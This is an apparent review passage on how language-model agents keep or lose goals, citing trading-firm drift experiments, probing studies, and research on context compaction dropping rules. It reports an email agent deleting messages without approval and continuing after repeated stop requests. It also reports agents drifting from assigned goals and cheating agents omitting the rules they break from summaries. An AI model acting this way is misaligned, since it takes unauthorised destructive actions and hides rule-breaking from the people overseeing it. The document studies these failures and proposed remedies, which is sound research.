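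On plain grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were among the best available when the grid was 7 by 7 squares, and 78.7% were when it was 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The agent succeeded every time in another version, where it had to fetch a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a useless key, the agent collected it in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that this comes from training, since keys usually help players progress in games. If so, the agent was influenced by a tendency to collect keys stored in its weights, as well as by the goal in its prompt.

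To find out what the network represented, the researchers trained probes on its activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason in words. Given a square's coordinates, a probe had to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A non-linear probe was right for up to about 75% of squares, while a linear probe was right for 39% on the same grids. The non-linear probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. The network seems to have had a rough map that was more reliable for the agent and the goal than for walls.

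After the model had reasoned, map accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, but a second kind of probe became better at predicting the next move. It was correct in 41.5% of cases before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better using activity from before the reasoning, though it still predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers suggest that reasoning turns a broad picture of the grid into a decision about what to do next. The network doesn't need to keep the picture, because it receives the grid again at the next step.

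They also found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the agent's own map, as recovered by the probe. This suggests that many mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, averaged over the grid sizes, 87% of the agent's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the recovered map, so the probes had missed some of what the agent was using.

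Changing the activity in a single layer never altered the agent's move, but changing it in all the layers at once did, provided the researchers made the change at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. When the old and new grids required the same move, the agent still made that move in all 144 tests, so the change had not simply broken the network. But replacing the activity for the grid's tokens in every layer is nearly the same as showing the network another grid. The result confirms that the network acts on what it has computed from the text, but the result doesn't isolate a representation of the goal.

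The study also does not test memory. The agent could see the whole grid, and the prompt restated the goal at every step, along with whether the agent was carrying the key. Arghal and colleagues chose this set-up partly to keep memory out of the results. They had also tried hiding distant squares until the agent came near them. In that version, the agent made little use of its earlier moves, although the text included the full history of them. It retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends that it had already found. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also retraced its steps and returned to known dead ends. Both models' written reasoning concentrated on the current position and hardly mentioned earlier moves.

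### Drift while the instruction is still there

An agent can gradually depart from its assigned goal, which is called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated trading firm. The system prompt made the agent a portfolio manager and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required different stocks. Each step was one quarter of trading, and the instruction remained in the agent's context throughout.

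They compared four conditions:

- **Baseline.** The agent pursued its goal undisturbed.
- **Pressure.** Emails and news articles argued for the other goal, without ever ordering the agent to change.
- **Goal switching.** The system prompt told the agent to pursue the other goal for a while, as a step towards its real one, and then switch back by itself.
- **Both.** The agent had to switch back while messages urged it not to.

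One score compares how much of its available money the agent put into the right stocks with the baseline:

drift = share in the baseline run − share in the test run

An agent that invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. If it does better under pressure, it scores zero. A separate score covers failures to act, when the agent keeps stocks it should have sold after switching back.

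The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only named the goal, pressure produced drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. With that stronger wording, goal switching was a harder test than pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even though some included over 90,000 tokens of pursuing the temporary goal first, but it did not always sell all the stocks it already held.

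Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the instruction was enough to cause the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and nearly all the drift scores were much lower. The dilution in the earlier example therefore cannot be the main explanation, at least for these models and lengths.

The researchers next suspected that the agents were copying patterns in their own past behaviour. They replaced everything the agent had written in the temporary phase with meaningless strings and left the users' messages in place. Drift scores rose with the number of these examples in the text, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to do worst. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The test is also indirect, because an agent that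 starts to write nonsense gets a high drift score for having stopped trading, which is different from taking up a rival goal.

Copying past actions would explain why agents drifted more after a switch in goals. An agent that repeats what it did last quarter can stay on course under pressure alone, but after a temporary goal it will keep doing what served that goal. Some of the persistence in the easier, pressure-only test may therefore have been closer to repetition than to pursuit of a goal, and an observer could not tell which until the agent had to act differently.

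In a final test, the researchers had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue from each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less, and Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks, though most of the individual differences were again too small to be conclusive. Sonnet's written reasoning may have contained reminders of the real goal. If so, the agent's own notes were a second place where the goal was kept.

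### Taking over a drifting agent's work

Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it with models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All of these resisted 30 steps of pressure with no drift apart from minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, with the original goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, often further than before. Models that reason in words before they act resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but then struggled to pursue it.

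A harder version added a temporary goal lasting 32 steps to the history. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited, so they evidently followed only part of the instruction.

Some of these failures may be misunderstandings of the prompt. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt said explicitly that the agent must use its entire budget, including stocks it already held. The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, while messages argued for treating the sickest first. Most models recovered from an inherited history in this task. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. However, they ran the emergency-room task only five times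 per model, and in the trading task, every takeover from a run under pressure started from the same drifting run.

These experiments suggest that keeping a goal's wording in the text an agent reads is not enough to keep the agent pursuing it. The same text includes the history, which is also evidence about what the agent is supposed to be doing. When the instruction and the history conflict, training determines which has more influence.

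### Changing the instruction partway

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal mid-run. An agent spent 15 steps maximising profits. The researchers then edited the system prompt to call for minimising emissions and continued for ten more steps without announcing the change. The history now showed the agent working towards a goal that its instructions didn't mention.

The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, while the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. In almost every run, the model clearly pursued one goal or the other.

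The models that kept pursuing the old goal cannot have retained it as leftover activity in the network. Cached keys and values depend on all the text before them, so an edit at the start makes the old entries out of date, and the software has to recompute them. Only the weights and the text remained. Since the weights had not changed, the old goal must have come from the record of what the agent had said and done, perhaps with some help from the messages, which argued for profits once the prompt called for lower emissions. In ordinary runs, an observer could not have distinguished the models that were following the instruction from those that could also take their goal from their own past.

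Here, the models that relied on their history kept the wrong goal. This resembles Carvalho and Nolfi's test, in which robots that relied on position went to the wrong destination after being moved.

How well a model keeps to its original, higher-ranked instructions when a user openly contradicts them is a weak predictor of how well it will keep to them over a long task. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt at the start of the run, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, although it had switched readily when the system prompt itself changed. Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the GPT models in this test, but it was among the models most easily led astray by an inherited history.

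### An agent that lost its instruction

In all these tests the system prompt stayed in the text, but compaction can remove it. The best-known case involves Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta. In February 2026, she connected her email to an agent built with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. In her account, which Simon Willison reproduces, she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to".

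According to Fortune (2026), the same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by Yue's account the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. It began deleting emails and continued after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

The accounts differ on the damage. Fortune reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The explanation that the agent lost an instruction comes from Yue alone. It could explain why the deletions started, but not why they continued after new messages telling the agent to stop.

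In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation under controlled conditions. In 100 sessions, they gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and instruction, and compacted the text when it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it broke the rule against deleting emails without approval in 30 of them. These included 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with violations fell from 30 to 13. The summary and emails were the same in both conditions, so the rule's absence was a cause of the deletions, but the remaining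 violations show that its presence was not enough to prevent them all.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar result across seven models and 1,323 runs. Agents broke a rule in 38% of runs when the summary had omitted it and in none when the summary had kept it. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for serious safety rules. One would expect this difference if training had already put the safety rules into the weights. An organisation's own policy exists only in the text, so the agent loses it when the summary leaves it out.

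### What summaries keep and what they drop

Language-model agents usually keep pursuing their main task after compaction, which replaces their earlier text with a summary. Salle and colleagues tested agents on replicating research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. They triggered compaction at different text lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the shortest setting, the GPT models' text was summarized 15 to 28 times per run on average. The setting made no measurable difference to the quality of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 on replicating papers at the shortest setting and about 0.60 when compaction was less frequent.

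Salle and colleagues attribute this resilience to the agents' files. The task stays the same throughout, and an agent that has lost track can open its half-finished program to see what it was building. External memory therefore holds much of the goal and nearly all of the progress. But when the software also saved the entire old text to a file and included the file's location in the summary, no model did better, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse.

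Rules about how to work leave no such trace. The agents rebuilding programs were told not to copy the original, not to use the internet and to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary starts from the last one, so a rule can't be recovered once it is lost.

After ten summaries, 36% of the rules were left. Only about 3% would have been left if every summary had lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first did on average. The difference is probably partly because the average combines very different models. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51.

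Agents that cheated in these runs had begun before the first summary, so losing these rules did not start the cheating. The researchers point out that cheating may instead have led agents to leave the rules out of their summaries, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

The same pattern appeared in real use. In 44 coding sessions with human users, summaries lost 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In the experiments, summaries lost rules even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model includes what it needs to continue, which it can do without the rules.

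In Wang and colleagues' study, summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average, while in the coding sessions even the kinds of rule lost most often survived more than 60% of the time. Their study also differed in mostly using smaller models and in usually giving each rule once, at the start of a text that was often pieced together from separate conversations on similar topics. In one set of texts, retention fell with length, from about 90% at 10,000 tokens to a much lower rate at 100,000.

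Simply cutting the old text works even worse. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent exchanges, almost none of the rules they had added survived. In a set of real programming tasks, however, 17.5% did, because the agents had sometimes restated a rule while working, so it was still in the recent text after the original was cut.

A goal that survives compaction is stable only in the looser sense, because the summary replaces the original words and every key and value computed from them. How much of the goal survives can depend on how one describes it. In one of the inbox sessions, the summary restated the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent was still pursuing its original goal if that goal was to clear out the inbox, but it had acquired a different one if the original was to propose deletions for the user to approve.

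Rules are lost when summaries rewrite them, so a simple remedy is to exempt them from rewriting. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting rules into a separate list and attach the list unchanged to every summary. This preserved over 90% of the rules, and agents then chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of tests, compared with about 54% after ordinary summaries. Chen's version, which pins the rules in place and uses about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero in the main experiments, though it still failed in some cases.
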